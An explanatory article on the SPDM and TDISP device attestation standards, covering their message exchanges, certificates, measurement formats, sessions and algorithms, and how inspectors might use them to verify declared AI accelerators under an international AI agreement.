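# SPDM and TDISP: device attestation standards for AI accelerators and their use in treaty verification

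## What device attestation is and who sets the standards

Device attestation is a technique by which a piece of hardware gives signed proof of what it is and what state it is in to someone who does not control it. Companies that rent computing power use it to check that a remote processor is genuine before they send it confidential data. An international agreement on AI could use the same technique for a harder task. For example, one state might declare a rack of 72 AI accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that train and run AI models), all of the same make and running the same version of the maker's firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. An inspector for the other side could not confirm this from labels and serial numbers on the casing, which anyone can print, or from the operator's management software, which the operator can set to display anything. The inspector would need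 evidence that comes from the chips themselves and that the operator cannot forge.

Two industry standards provide much of the machinery for device attestation. SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, defines the messages a device uses to prove its identity and report its firmware. TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, builds on SPDM to securely connect a device such as a GPU to a virtual machine that the computer's operator cannot inspect. Engineers wrote both standards for commercial data centres, not arms control, so it is unclear how far a treaty could rely on them.

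### The parts of a proof

The proof depends on a device key, a secret number that belongs to one chip and should never leave it. The chip signs messages with this key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make one. A certificate links the public key to a particular device. The chip maker signs that certificate, usually through one or more intermediate certificates, and the chain begins with a root certificate that the maker signs for itself. An inspector with the genuine root certificate can therefore confirm that the maker vouched for this chip.

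The proof includes a hash of the firmware, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single bit of the firmware changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to build different firmware with the same hash. A measurement is typically a hash of this kind, though DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines the word more broadly, to cover any representation of a device's hardware, firmware, software or configuration data. The component that takes the first measurement when the chip powers up is called the root of trust, and no earlier component checks it. It is usually a small block of circuitry with code that nobody can alter after manufacture. If it has a flaw, or if the maker left a back door in it, the later measurements can't be relied on.

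A recording of last month's answer would pass all of these checks. To prevent this, the inspector sends a nonce, a fresh number that nobody else could have predicted, and the chip includes it in what it signs. An old recording fails because it contains an old nonce.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, explains the commercial need for it. Companies used to run their own data centres with their own staff, but many now rent shared machines that may be half the world away. It no longer seems far-fetched that an attacker with laboratory equipment could open a running server. Customers also may not want to trust the hypervisor, the provider's software that manages all the virtual machines on a computer. With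 a TEE, the hypervisor still allocates memory, but the customer's virtual machine controls the encryption keys for it.

### Who does what: the RATS roles

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, defined the usual names for the parties to an attestation in RFC 9334. This document, published in January 2023, sets out an architecture for remote attestation procedures (RATS).

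In its terms, the accelerator is the attester, which produces evidence consisting of the signed measurements and the certificates. The verifier checks that evidence and issues a result, which the relying party acts on. For the inspector's rack, the verifier would be software run by the inspectorate, and the relying party would be the government or treaty body that decides whether the declaration holds. An endorser vouches for the attester's hardware and key. A reference value provider publishes the values that genuine measurements should match, such as the hash of each official firmware release. Without reference values, the verifier can confirm that a hash is validly signed but cannot tell which firmware it belongs to.

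One organisation can hold several of these roles. In ordinary commerce the chip maker is normally both endorser and reference value provider, and it may run the verifier as well. A customer who has decided to buy that maker's chips can accept this. Under a treaty it becomes a serious problem, because the maker is subject to one of the governments involved. If Nvidia vouches for American racks and Huawei for Chinese ones, each side has to accept the word of a firm that answers to the other. The architecture allows other arrangements, such as a joint body that runs the verifier or derives the reference values from source code it has inspected, but the parties would have to negotiate them.

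A rack also contains many attesters. RFC 9334 allows for composite devices, in which one lead attester collects evidence from the components around it, as a server's host processor might do for its GPUs. This is convenient for an inspector with 72 chips to check, but the inspector then depends on the lead attester to forward all the evidence it received, and the lead attester usually belongs to the operator.

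### DMTF and PCI-SIG

DMTF, formerly the Distributed Management Task Force, is a non-profit industry association that writes standards for managing servers, storage and networks. Its board members are Broadcom, Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Lenovo, Positivo Tecnologia and Verizon. Lenovo is Chinese, as are several other DMTF members. Huawei, formerly a board member, is now at the "Leadership" level, just below the board. Alibaba and the server makers H3C, IEIT Systems and xFusion are also at that level, as are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft. The processor designer Loongson is one level lower, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute is an alliance partner.

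A DMTF member has not necessarily helped write SPDM or built it into its chips. DMTF credits 41 people as contributors to the current version, including three each from Alibaba, Lenovo and Nvidia, but none from Huawei, which makes the Ascend line of AI accelerators. Some accelerator designers, including Amazon and the Chinese company Cambricon, are not DMTF members. It matters for a treaty that Chinese firms helped write SPDM, because a Chinese negotiator who received a proposal based on it could ask those firms what it contains.

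PCI-SIG is the consortium that owns the specifications for PCI Express (PCIe), which connects most accelerators to a server's main processor. It has a flatter structure than DMTF. *PCI SIG Reaches Milestone of 1000 Member Companies Worldwide* describes a single tier of membership, in which any member may run for the board and review draft specifications.

DMTF defines a message exchange that can run over many kinds of connection, and PCI-SIG defines how to run it over PCIe and what a device must do afterwards. A short Siemens glossary for engineers divides the PCIe side into several parts, which the table lists along with SPDM.

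| Layer | Set by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM, Security Protocol and Data Model | DMTF | Defines the messages for identity, measurements and encrypted sessions |
| DOE, Data Object Exchange | PCI-SIG | Transports data objects, SPDM messages among them, to and from the device |
| CMA, Component Measurement and Authentication | PCI-SIG | Lays down how PCIe devices use SPDM |
| IDE, Integrity and Data Encryption | PCI-SIG | Encrypts traffic on the PCIe link and detects tampering with it |
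| TDISP, TEE Device Interface Security Protocol | PCI-SIG | Admits a device interface to a confidential virtual machine, one that runs inside a processor's TEE |

No layer in the table determines whether to trust the device. DMTF limits SPDM to supplying the information that a security policy needs and leaves the policy to others. This is an advantage for a treaty because the parties can write their own rules without changing the protocol.

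### From a single company's specification to an ISO standard

The idea of a PCIe device that authenticates itself began with Intel. In March 2018, Firmware Security's *Intel publishes PCIe Device Security Enhancements spec* (2018) reported on an Intel specification for device authentication and firmware measurement, intended in part to detect counterfeit and malicious devices. Intel has since deprecated the specification and now directs implementers to SPDM and to PCI-SIG's notices on CMA and DOE.

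Version 1.0.0 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2019) covered only identity and measurements. Its cover is dated 22 December 2019, although the change log in later editions gives 16 October. Version 1.1 added encrypted sessions in July 2020, and DMTF issued version 1.2 in November 2021 and version 1.3 in April 2023. Version 1.4, dated 15 May 2025, added signatures and key exchange meant to withstand future quantum computers.

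PCI-SIG was working on its own standards over the same period. Solomon dates the change notice that introduced IDE to late 2021 and the one for CMA to about the same time. Neither provided a common procedure for managing these features across different makers' products. PCI-SIG developed TDISP over almost two years to provide one, and in January 2023 Solomon described its change notice as recent. TDISP is now chapter 11 of the PCIe 6.1 specification. According to a Linux kernel patch, *PCI/TSM: Authenticate devices via platform TSM*, it can serve confidential virtual machines on Intel, AMD, Arm and RISC-V processors. Support is optional, so a maker can sell an accelerator that conforms to PCIe but lacks TDISP.

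In February 2026, ISO/IEC became the second publisher of SPDM. Its *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (ISO/IEC 25706:2026) reproduces four DMTF documents: the SPDM specification, a companion specification for encrypted messages, and two on sending both kinds of message over the bus that servers use for internal management. The collection uses SPDM version 1.3.1, which is older than the version DMTF had published nine months earlier and lacks the quantum-resistant algorithms. The parties to an agreement meant to last for decades would want those algorithms, because anyone who could forge a maker's signature could forge the whole proof.

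ISO status has limited value for a treaty drafter. It provides a fixed, dated text, so the parties know exactly which words they have agreed to. The United States and China both take part, through national bodies, in the two international organisations that publish the standard, which should make it easier to accept as a citation than a document from an American trade association. World Trade Organization rules also encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, which may help when each party writes the agreement into domestic law.

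SPDM remains voluntary as an ISO standard, so no chip maker has to implement it. ISO adoption does not certify any particular chip, and it is not an independent security review. DMTF prepared the text under its own editorial rules, and the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology adopted it through a procedure for existing specifications. ISO and IEC report that they had received no notice of patents needed to implement the standard, and they take no position on the validity of such patent claims. TDISP is not part of the ISO/IEC standard, so a treaty drafter who wants to include it has to cite PCI-SIG.

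In practice, products follow neither publisher's latest text. Intel's *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility*, a tool for testing whether devices work with Intel's confidential-computing hardware, refers to SPDM 1.2.2. DMTF's rules allow two endpoints with different minor versions to use the lower one, with only that version's functions, but each implementer decides whether a newer endpoint will do so. A treaty that required "SPDM" without specifying a version would leave unclear which functions the inspector could rely on, and one that required version 1.4 might exclude most of the chips already installed.

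### Carrying a statement and producing it truthfully

A standard cannot necessarily verify a fact just because its specification has a field that could hold it. The device may be unable to report that fact truthfully.

SPDM can carry nearly any kind of information. Measurements may describe configuration as well as firmware, and DMTF also provides for vendor-defined messages whose content is up to the maker. A maker could use one of these to report that a chip is in a certain building, or that it performed a certain number of operations last month. A valid signature on the report would prove that it came from a holder of the device key and that nobody changed it in transit. The truth of the report would still depend on what happened inside the chip before it signed.

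Firmware is a good candidate for attestation, because the chip's own start-up code loads the firmware and can hash it in the process. This happens inside the chip, so the operator has no natural opportunity to interfere between the hashing and the signing. Location is harder to attest, because an ordinary accelerator has no component that measures where it is, and a location field would hold whatever someone had written into it. The inspector's rack already has this problem. Seventy-two valid answers show that 72 device keys signed the inspector's nonces, but not that the chips holding those keys are in the rack, since a cable could lead to chips in another hall. A count of operations is an intermediate case, because a chip could keep one, but only if its maker built a counter that survives a restart and that the operator cannot reset to zero.

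Devices can also measure accurately without a shared standard for reporting the results. Two makers might each build an accurate operation counter but use different message formats, units and definitions of an operation. A verifier could not add up the two counts without a common definition.

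## How SPDM proves a device's identity and firmware

In an SPDM exchange, a requester, usually software on the server's main processor, sends requests to a responder, usually the device, which answers them. The operator owns the main processors in the rack of 72 accelerators being inspected, so the inspector would supply the nonces, let the operator's servers pass the messages to each chip, and check the complete record afterwards.

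A full check takes seven pairs of messages. In the first three, the two sides agree on a protocol version, the device's capabilities and the algorithms. In the last four, they exchange certificate digests, the certificates, a challenge and the measurements. DMTF requires every device to support only the first three, so a chip can conform to SPDM and still be unable to prove its identity or report its firmware. An agreement would have to require the last four by name.

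### Version, capabilities and algorithms

The requester first sends GET_VERSION, a four-byte message that keeps its version 1.0 format in every later version so that old and new products can communicate. The device replies with the versions it supports, and the requester should choose the latest one they both support. GET_VERSION also resets the connection. The device discards whatever it had agreed with that requester and ends any encrypted sessions between them.

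The requester uses GET_CAPABILITIES to query the device's optional functions. The reply consists mostly of flags, including ones that show whether the device can report measurements and, if so, whether it can sign them. Another flag, MEAS_FRESH_CAP, shows whether the device can measure itself again without a restart. In the third pair of messages, NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, the requester lists the hash and signature algorithms it accepts, and the device selects one of each.

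These six messages are not signed when they are sent. An attacker on the connection could, for example, delete the newer versions from the device's list to push both sides towards an older version with fewer functions. The two sides can detect this later because each keeps a copy of the six messages, and the device includes its copy in the text that it eventually signs. If an attacker has changed anything, the copies differ and the signature check fails. A requester that left the negotiation out of its check would miss the tampering.

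An attacker could evade the signature check in one way, by clearing all the flags for signing. The device would then appear unable to sign anything, so no signature would arrive to expose the change. The verifier therefore needs its own rule to reject any device that offers only unsigned measurements.

### Digests, certificates and the challenge

A requester sends GET_DIGESTS to get a hash of each certificate chain on the device. If the hashes match the copies it stored earlier, it doesn't need to fetch the chains again. This step only saves time, so skipping it and fetching the chains gives an attacker no advantage.

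The requester uses GET_CERTIFICATE to fetch the device's certificate chain, in several pieces if necessary. DMTF gives the example of a device with a 2,048-byte buffer that sends a 2,560-byte chain in two parts. The requester checks the signature on each certificate, from the root down to the device's own. The root must match a copy the requester already trusts, because an attacker can create a root certificate too. Without these checks, an attacker could generate a key pair, write a certificate for it and pass off other hardware as a genuine accelerator.

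A valid certificate chain does not by itself prove that a device is genuine, because anyone who has queried a genuine chip can copy its chain into a counterfeit. The requester therefore sends a CHALLENGE message, which contains a 32-byte nonce and the number of the certificate chain that the device should use. The device replies with a hash of that chain, its own 32-byte random number, and a signature that covers the exchange up to that point. A counterfeit with copied certificates lacks the private key, so it cannot produce a valid signature.

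The requester can also ask for a measurement summary in the same reply. The summary is a single hash of either all the device's measurements or only those that the security of the answer depends on. An inspector with 72 supposedly identical chips could compare 72 short values instead of several hundred. However, a mismatch would not show which measurement differed, and some devices report values that legitimately differ between units.

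GET_MEASUREMENTS comes last. The requester can ask how many measurements the device has, request one of them by number, or request them all. It then compares the measurements it receives with the values it expects. If it skipped this step, a genuine chip whose firmware an attacker had altered would still pass the challenge, as long as the chip's key remained usable.

DMTF recommends at least one successful challenge before requesting measurements, even though a signature on the measurements also shows that the device holds its key. The measurement signature covers the negotiation and the measurement messages, but not the messages that carried the certificates. The order matters because a measurement request clears the record that the challenge would have signed.

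### Certificate slots and who fills them

A device stores its certificate chains in up to eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. Each slot is either empty or holds one complete chain, though version 1.4 also allows a slot to hold a key that has no certificate yet. Slot 0 is the default, and it must contain a valid chain before the device leaves the trusted environment where it receives its identity, usually the maker's factory. DMTF recommends that the device's certificate in slot 0 be valid until the end of the year 9999, so that it never expires in use.

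Other parties may fill the remaining slots, 1 to 7, after manufacture. DMTF names the company that assembles the server and an end user such as an IT administrator. They can install certificates with the SPDM message SET_CERTIFICATE, but devices are not required to support it, and some need a restart to complete the installation. These certificates may have ordinary expiry dates, in which case somebody has to renew them.

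A treaty inspectorate could use a spare slot in the same way. On the first visit, an inspector would check the maker's certificate chain in slot 0, then issue a certificate for that chip and install it. On later visits, the inspector could check the chip against the inspectorate's own root certificate. If the certificates lasted one year, each chip would need a new one every year to stay in good standing. The inspector would still have to trust the maker on the first visit, unless there were an independent way to examine the chip.

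The operator could also fill a slot with a certificate that describes the device however the operator likes. For slots above 0, DMTF allows "generic" certificates, which have hardly any required contents beyond the key. A signature that verifies against the chain in slot 3 therefore proves only what that chain's issuer vouched for. The requester names a slot in every challenge, and the signed reply repeats the slot number and lists the slots that hold certificates. A verifier can therefore detect the substitution of one slot for another, or a chain added since an earlier check.

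The certificate chain in slot 0 can take two forms. In the simpler one, the last certificate contains the chip's permanent key. In the other, which DMTF calls the alias model, the permanent key signs one or more further certificates that the device makes for itself. The device may derive the keys in these certificates from a measurement of its firmware, so the same chip could sign with a different key after a firmware update. An inspectorate's register of chips should therefore list the permanent key, which stays the same whatever firmware the chip runs. DMTF strongly recommends that new devices mark the certificate containing this key.

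SPDM can also work without certificates. The maker gives the requester the device's public key in a trusted environment, and the requester checks signatures directly against that key. An inspectorate could similarly collect the public keys of all declared chips at a supervised installation.

### The measurement block

A device reports each measurement in a block. The block starts with four bytes of description:

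- the index, one byte, which is the measurement's number on that device;
- the measurement specification, one byte, which shows whose format the rest of the block follows;
- the size of the rest, two bytes.

In DMTF's own format, three more bytes come before the value, one for its type and two for its length. The top bit of the type byte shows whether the value is a hash or raw data, and the other seven bits hold one of the codes below. The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal (base-16) number.

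| Code | What the value describes |
|---|---|
| 0x0 | Immutable ROM, the code that nobody can change after manufacture |
| 0x1 | Mutable firmware |
| 0x2 | Hardware configuration |
| 0x3 | Firmware configuration |
| 0x4 | Manifest in a free format |
| 0x5 | Device mode, including debugging |
| 0x6 | Version number of the mutable firmware |
| 0x7 | Security version number of the mutable firmware |
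| 0x8 | Running hash over a series of items |
| 0x9 | Information with no bearing on security |
| 0xA | Manifest in a format set by a named body or vendor |

A rule such as "nothing older than release 5" is easier to write with version numbers than with firmware hashes. The security version number suits such rules better than the ordinary version number because makers typically raise it only when a release fixes a security flaw. DMTF also recommends a fixed format for it, an eight-byte integer, but leaves the format of the ordinary version number to the maker.

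The running hash combines many items in a single value. It starts as a string of zeros. For each new item, the device joins the current value to the item and hashes the result:

new value = hash(old value followed by the new item)

The final value depends on every item and their order. A verifier also needs a log of the items to identify them.

Device mode is the most useful of the standard measurement types for an inspector who suspects the owner. It shows whether the device is in normal operation, recovery, repair or some other state, and whether anyone has switched on debugging. "Invasive" debugging may let its user alter what the chip does, so a chip in that mode can't be relied on to report truthfully. Separate bits show whether invasive debugging is active now, has been active since the last restart, or has been active at any time since the chip left manufacturing mode. A device need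 not support all of these, so a second set of bits shows which states it can report. A verifier has to read both sets, because a zero in the first may mean either "no" or "not reported".

Most measurement indexes have no common meaning across devices. DMTF reserves 0xFD for a manifest and 0xFE for device mode, and leaves 0x01 to 0xEF for the maker to assign. Index 4 might be a firmware hash on one accelerator and a configuration setting on another. The manifest can describe what each index contains, but DMTF does not define the format of its contents. An inspectorate dealing with several makers would need a separate interpretation table for each product.

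### What the signature covers

The device computes its measurement signature over a log with the following contents:

log = negotiation messages + all measurement requests + all measurement responses

The signed log leaves out only the signature itself. The requester can collect several measurements unsigned and ask for a signature on the final response, and that signature covers the whole series. If the requester sends any other kind of message in between, the log restarts, and no later signature will cover the earlier measurements. DMTF therefore recommends that a requester not use any measurement until it has checked the signature. The signed response can also indicate that an earlier value has since changed.

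In an inspection, the requester is the operator's server and the verifier is the inspector, so the inspector needs the operator's entire message log, not just the last message. If the operator withholds or alters any part of the log, the signature will not match. The inspector should also check the signed requests for a flag that asks for the values that will apply after a pending update. If the operator's server set this flag, a chip still running forbidden firmware, with a permitted release waiting to take effect, could return the permitted release's hash under a valid signature.

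The requester's nonce is in the same log, so a replayed response fails. With 2²⁵⁶ possible values, a randomly chosen nonce will in practice never repeat. But an operator who could guess tomorrow's nonce could load the permitted firmware today, obtain a signed response for that nonce, and then switch to other firmware. DMTF recommends but does not require that the requester choose a random value. The parties to an agreement would want to require it and to decide who generates the nonces.

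The device also contributes a random number, so the requester cannot choose all of the text that the device signs. The device includes a fixed label in that text, with different labels for challenges and measurements, so nobody can present one kind of signature as the other.

### The size of a signed answer

The field lengths in DMTF's specification let us calculate how much data an inspection would produce. Suppose a chip reports five measurements, each a SHA-384 hash, and signs with a P-384 elliptic-curve key. Each measurement block takes 55 bytes, made up of two headers of 4 and 3 bytes and a 48-byte hash. The signature takes 96 bytes.

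| Part of the response | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Message header | 4 |
| Number of blocks | 1 |
| Total length of the blocks | 3 |
| Five measurement blocks (5 × 55) | 275 |
| Device's random number | 32 |
| Length of the optional extra data | 2 |
| Optional extra data | 0 |
| Copy of the requester's context field | 8 |
| Signature | 96 |
| **Total** | **421** |

With *n* such measurements, the size is 146 + 55*n* bytes, plus any optional extra data. The request takes another 45 bytes, 32 of them for the nonce. The signed responses for all 72 chips in the rack total 30,312 bytes, excluding connection overhead, and the results for a large data centre would fit on a memory stick. The quantum-resistant signatures in version 1.4 are much longer. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, which increases the five-measurement response from 421 bytes to 4,952. Even then, the volume of data would not prevent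 frequent checks.

### Real entries: Nvidia's ConnectX-8

Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists what the ConnectX-8 reports. This commercial network adapter connects a server to the other machines in a cluster. The longest of Nvidia's three versions of the list has 51 indexes, but 32 of them are reserved and hold only a filler value. Some of the others are shown here.

| Index | Content | Type byte | Value size in bytes |
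|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | Hashes of four sets of firmware configuration, two from Nvidia and two from the server maker | 0x03 | 64 each |
| 8 | Version number of the network firmware | 0x83 | 3 |
| 10 | Security version number of the network firmware | 0x83 | 1 |
| 11 | Hash of the network firmware | 0x01 | 64 |
| 12 | Hash of the hardware configuration | 0x02 | 64 |
| 13 | Hash of the hardware configuration particular to that unit | 0x02 | 64 |
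| 14 | Status of debug tokens | 0x83 | 4 |
| 17 | Maker and model identifiers | 0x81 | 9 |

Index 14, which reports the status of debug tokens, would interest an inspector most. A debug token unlocks restricted functions, for example for customer support. For each of three types of token, one bit shows whether anyone has applied it since the last restart, and another shows whether it is in use now. All these bits are 0 in Nvidia's reference data, so any other value needs an explanation. Indexes 15 and 16 hold firmware hashes that should also appear in two certificates in the device's chain, so a verifier can check the certificates and the measurements against each other.

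The entries also show that a verifier can't rely on the standard types alone. SPDM has codes for debug status (0x5), version numbers (0x6) and security version numbers (0x7), but Nvidia reports all three under 0x83, the code for raw data about firmware configuration. A general-purpose verifier that searched for those codes would not find any version number, although the device reports several. The meaning of an index also varies within this one product. Index 14 is the debug status in the longest list, reserved in another, and a firmware hash in the shortest. Index 1 holds a version number, apparently that of the list itself, so a verifier presumably has to read that entry before it can interpret the rest.

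The shortest list has 16 entries, whose values total 637 bytes. With seven bytes of description for each entry and the same signature as in the worked example, a full signed response would be 895 bytes in the version 1.4 layout.

Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the SPDM functions that the company's network devices support. The devices use SPDM 1.1 with SHA-384 and P-384, and they can sign their measurements. The list does not include the SET_CERTIFICATE command, so an inspectorate could not use SPDM to install its own certificate on such a device. It would have to rely on Nvidia's certificate chain or keep its own register of keys.

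### How long the exchange takes

SPDM sets loose time limits. A device normally has up to 100 milliseconds to answer a message that needs no cryptography. For messages that do, the device announces its own limit as a power of two in microseconds, so an exponent of 20 would allow slightly over a second. It may also ask for more time.

Alves, Albertini and Simplicio published the earliest detailed timings in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023). No SPDM hardware they could test was on general sale, so they emulated two devices in software on a desktop PC. One was a simple random number generator, on which they timed each message 100 times, and the other was a hard disk. They used SPDM 1.1 with P-384 signatures from the device and five measurements of 128 bytes each.

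On the requester's side, fetching and checking the certificates took 17.4 milliseconds. Obtaining and verifying all five measurements took 7.9 milliseconds at once and 9.0 milliseconds one at a time. The challenge needed about as many processor cycles as the measurements. On the device's side, the challenge and the measurements each took about 3.5 milliseconds, presumably spent mostly on computing the signature.

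For the disk, Alves and colleagues measured the start-up time of the whole virtual computer. It rose by about 66 milliseconds, from 3.48 to 3.55 seconds, when the disk had to authenticate itself with certificates and set up an encrypted session. The figure comes from only 15 start-ups, and the times had a standard deviation of more than a second, so this comparison alone could not establish such a small difference. The difference is more believable because the separate message timings add up to a similar figure. The paper's closing remarks put the typical added start-up time at about 50 milliseconds.

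The same experiment also measured data transfer. In one test, sequential read speed fell from 2.0 gigabytes per second to 28 megabytes per second because software had to encrypt and decrypt every transfer. Mixed random reading and writing showed no significant slowdown. The slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic, not from attestation, so it doesn't affect an inspector who only wants signed measurements.

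*A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test, in which SPDM checks were built into UEFI firmware, the software that starts a PC before the operating system loads. The firmware authenticates and measures every device connected over PCIe or USB, and each device authenticates the firmware in return. If a device fails, the computer continues to start but does not use it. On average, the checks increased the number of instructions the firmware executed by 13% and the number of processor cycles by 8%. This test was also run in emulation, and it measured the processor's work rather than elapsed time.

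Neither experiment timed a real accelerator, whose security processor may be much slower than a desktop PC. Based on the 2023 timings, certificates, challenge and measurements together would take roughly 33 milliseconds per chip. Checking a rack of 72 chips one after another would take around two and a half seconds. If each chip took ten times as long, an inspector could still finish the rack in under half a minute.

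### Limits of a valid answer

Even if all 72 chips answer, every signature is valid and every firmware hash matches an official release, the inspector does not know that the firmware is benign. A hash identifies a piece of software but does not show what it does. If the official release contains a serious bug, or a function that the maker added for its own government, the chip will still report a matching hash and pass. To rule this out, somebody has to examine the source code and confirm that it compiles to firmware with the same hash.

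The measurements a device returns may also be out of date. A fresh nonce proves only that the device signed them recently. Unless the device sets the MEAS_FRESH_CAP flag, it may return values it computed at its last restart, which could be months ago. Nvidia does not list this flag among the capabilities of its network devices. If an attacker had exploited a bug to change the running code since that restart, the device would still return the old hash under a new signature. DMTF's remedy is to restart the device before requesting measurements. This interrupts whatever the chip is computing, so an operator in the middle of a long training run would probably object.

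Even a fresh measurement does not show what firmware the chip will be running a minute later. The operator could wait for the inspector's check to finish, restart the chip with different firmware, and restore the permitted version before the next check. More frequent checks leave less time for this, and checks at random times make it riskier for the operator. If firmware changes while the device is running, SPDM requires the device, outside an encrypted session, to ignore requests or return an error until the requester starts again with GET_VERSION. This keeps a requester from mixing old and new values, but it does not alert an inspector who has already left.

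Finally, the responses cover only the chips that the inspector queries. Each SPDM connection links one requester with one responder, and the seven message pairs include no request for a list of neighbouring devices. An inspector who receives valid responses from 72 accelerators could still miss a 73rd in the same rack, or a thousand in the next building, if the operator never connects them to the inspector's software.

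## SPDM sessions, choice of algorithms and formal security analysis

An inspector can collect signed measurements over an open connection, because the signature exposes any alteration. But others can read the contents, and the device can't check who is asking. SPDM sessions, introduced in version 1.1, address both problems. Within a session, the requester and the device encrypt their messages, authenticate them, or both.

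An SPDM session protects messages only from parties other than the requester and the device. If the operator's server is the requester, the operator holds the session keys and can read every message. To prevent this, the inspectorate's computer would have to be the requester, and the operator's server would only forward messages it cannot decrypt.

A session that stays open could also help the inspector notice firmware changes between checks. When opening a session, the requester can require the device to end it when an update that affects its measurements becomes active. The two sides can agree to exchange regular heartbeat messages, and either side ends the session if it receives nothing for two heartbeat periods. However, the device's firmware carries out these rules, so malicious firmware could ignore them. The operator could also break the connection and blame a network fault, so the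 parties would need to agree on how many broken sessions to tolerate.

### Key exchange with certificates

The two sides first need a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot learn, which SPDM usually creates with Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both sides know a number *g* and a prime *p*. The requester picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*ᵃ by *p*. The device picks a secret *b* and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*. Each side raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret, and both get *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*.

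With *g* = 5, *p* = 23, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15, the two sides send 8 and 19, and both arrive at 2. Anyone could break this example by trial and error, but real exchanges use numbers of at least 2,048 bits, or elliptic curves.

Diffie-Hellman alone does not show who sent the numbers, so SPDM combines it with the device's signature. Once the requester has the device's certificates, the exchange takes four messages:

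1. The requester sends KEY_EXCHANGE, with its Diffie-Hellman number, 32 random bytes and the certificate slot that the device should use.
2. The device replies with its own number and random bytes. It signs the exchange so far, including the negotiation messages and a hash of its certificate chain.
3. The requester checks the signature and sends FINISH, which contains an HMAC, a check value that only someone with the shared secret can compute.
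4. The device checks the HMAC and confirms with FINISH_RSP.

The requester can also ask the device to include a summary hash of its measurements in the second message. The same signature then covers both the hash and the device's Diffie-Hellman number, so the inspector knows that the chip reporting those measurements is the one at the other end of the session.

Both sides then derive the session keys with two standard functions. Extract condenses its input into a secret of fixed length, and Expand derives further secrets from it, a different one for each label:

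handshake secret = Extract(salt, shared secret)

handshake key material = Expand(handshake secret, label, TH1)

master secret = Extract(Expand(handshake secret, "derived"), zeros)

data key material = Expand(master secret, label, TH2)

TH1 is a hash of the negotiation and key-exchange messages, and TH2 also covers the finishing messages. If an attacker alters any of these messages, the two sides derive different keys and cannot decrypt each other's traffic. The labels differ for each direction, so requests and responses use different keys.

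DMTF recommends new Diffie-Hellman values for every session. If both sides do this and delete the old secrets, someone who later steals the device's signing key still can't decrypt recordings of earlier sessions.

### Pre-shared keys

Some devices cannot perform public-key cryptography or process certificates. For these, SPDM offers a mode in which both sides hold the same secret key before they connect. The manufacturer might install this key in the factory. DMTF says the key should have at least 128 bits and recommends 256. A device can support any number of keys without storing them by deriving each one from a secret in its hardware and a non-secret value that the requester sends.

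The requester starts with PSK_EXCHANGE, which contains a nonce or a counter that never repeats. The device normally replies with its own nonce and an HMAC, and the requester sends back an HMAC in PSK_FINISH, so each side proves that it knows the key. Both sides derive the session keys with the same functions as before, but use the pre-shared key as the shared secret.

A device that cannot generate a nonce may leave it out. In that case there is no PSK_FINISH message, and an attacker could open a session by replaying an old recording. The attacker still could not read the session's contents without the keys.

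Answers authenticated with a pre-shared key would be poor evidence in a treaty dispute. The inspectorate holds the same key as the chip, so it could fabricate the chip's answers, and the inspected party could accuse it of doing so. The inspectorate can show a signed answer to a third party as evidence, because only the chip should hold the signing key.

A session with a pre-shared key is also not tied to any signature the inspector received earlier, so the device that answered the challenge and the device in the session could be different chips. DMTF therefore advises requesters not to open such a session after a signed response, unless some other cryptographic link shows that the response and the session involve the same device.

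### What mutual authentication adds

In the certificate-based exchange, only the device has to prove its identity. If the device also has to authenticate the requester, it sets a flag in its reply to KEY_EXCHANGE. It can then fetch the requester's certificates, and the requester signs the exchange in its FINISH message. The same procedure works with public keys that each side received in advance. Authentication with pre-shared secret keys is normally mutual, since each side has to prove that it has the key.

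Mutual authentication adds little if the inspector only wants to read measurements, because the chip can return the same signed measurements to anyone. It matters if the chip should accept certain commands only from the inspectorate, such as those that install a certificate in a spare slot or change a limit on the chip's use. Without mutual authentication, the operator's server could send the same commands. The chip would first need the inspectorate's root certificate or public key, so the parties would have to agree on who installs it and prevent the operator from replacing it.

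### Negotiating algorithms

The device chooses among the algorithms the requester offers. Cremers, Dax and Naska noted in *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023) that the standard does not prescribe how to choose, so a device may select a weaker algorithm even if both sides support a stronger one. A verifier should therefore accept only evidence signed with algorithms it considers adequate.

DMTF's version 1.4 lists the following algorithms.

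| Purpose | Western | Chinese | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | RSA, ECDSA, EdDSA | SM2 | ML-DSA, SLH-DSA |
| Hashes | SHA-2, SHA-3 | SM3 | No separate entry |
| Key exchange | Diffie-Hellman, with large primes or elliptic curves | SM2 | ML-KEM |
| Session encryption | AES-GCM, ChaCha20-Poly1305 | SM4-GCM | No separate entry |

SPDM has included the Chinese algorithms since version 1.2 and the post-quantum ones since version 1.4. It included some of the Western ones earlier, since Nvidia's network devices use them with version 1.1. For algorithms not in the table, SPDM has fields in which the two sides can refer to another standards body's list.

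If the Chinese government distrusts American cryptography, it could therefore ask for evidence hashed with SM3 and signed with SM2, without any change to the protocol. The two governments could also each use their own algorithms if the chip supported both. The device selects only one signature algorithm per connection, so the inspector would connect twice and collect two signed answers.

Version 1.4 does not support hybrid algorithms, which combine a traditional algorithm with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. An inspector could instead connect twice, once with each kind of signature, but neither session would be protected by both key exchanges. Post-quantum key exchange may be more urgent than post-quantum signatures if sessions carry secrets, because someone could record a session today and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

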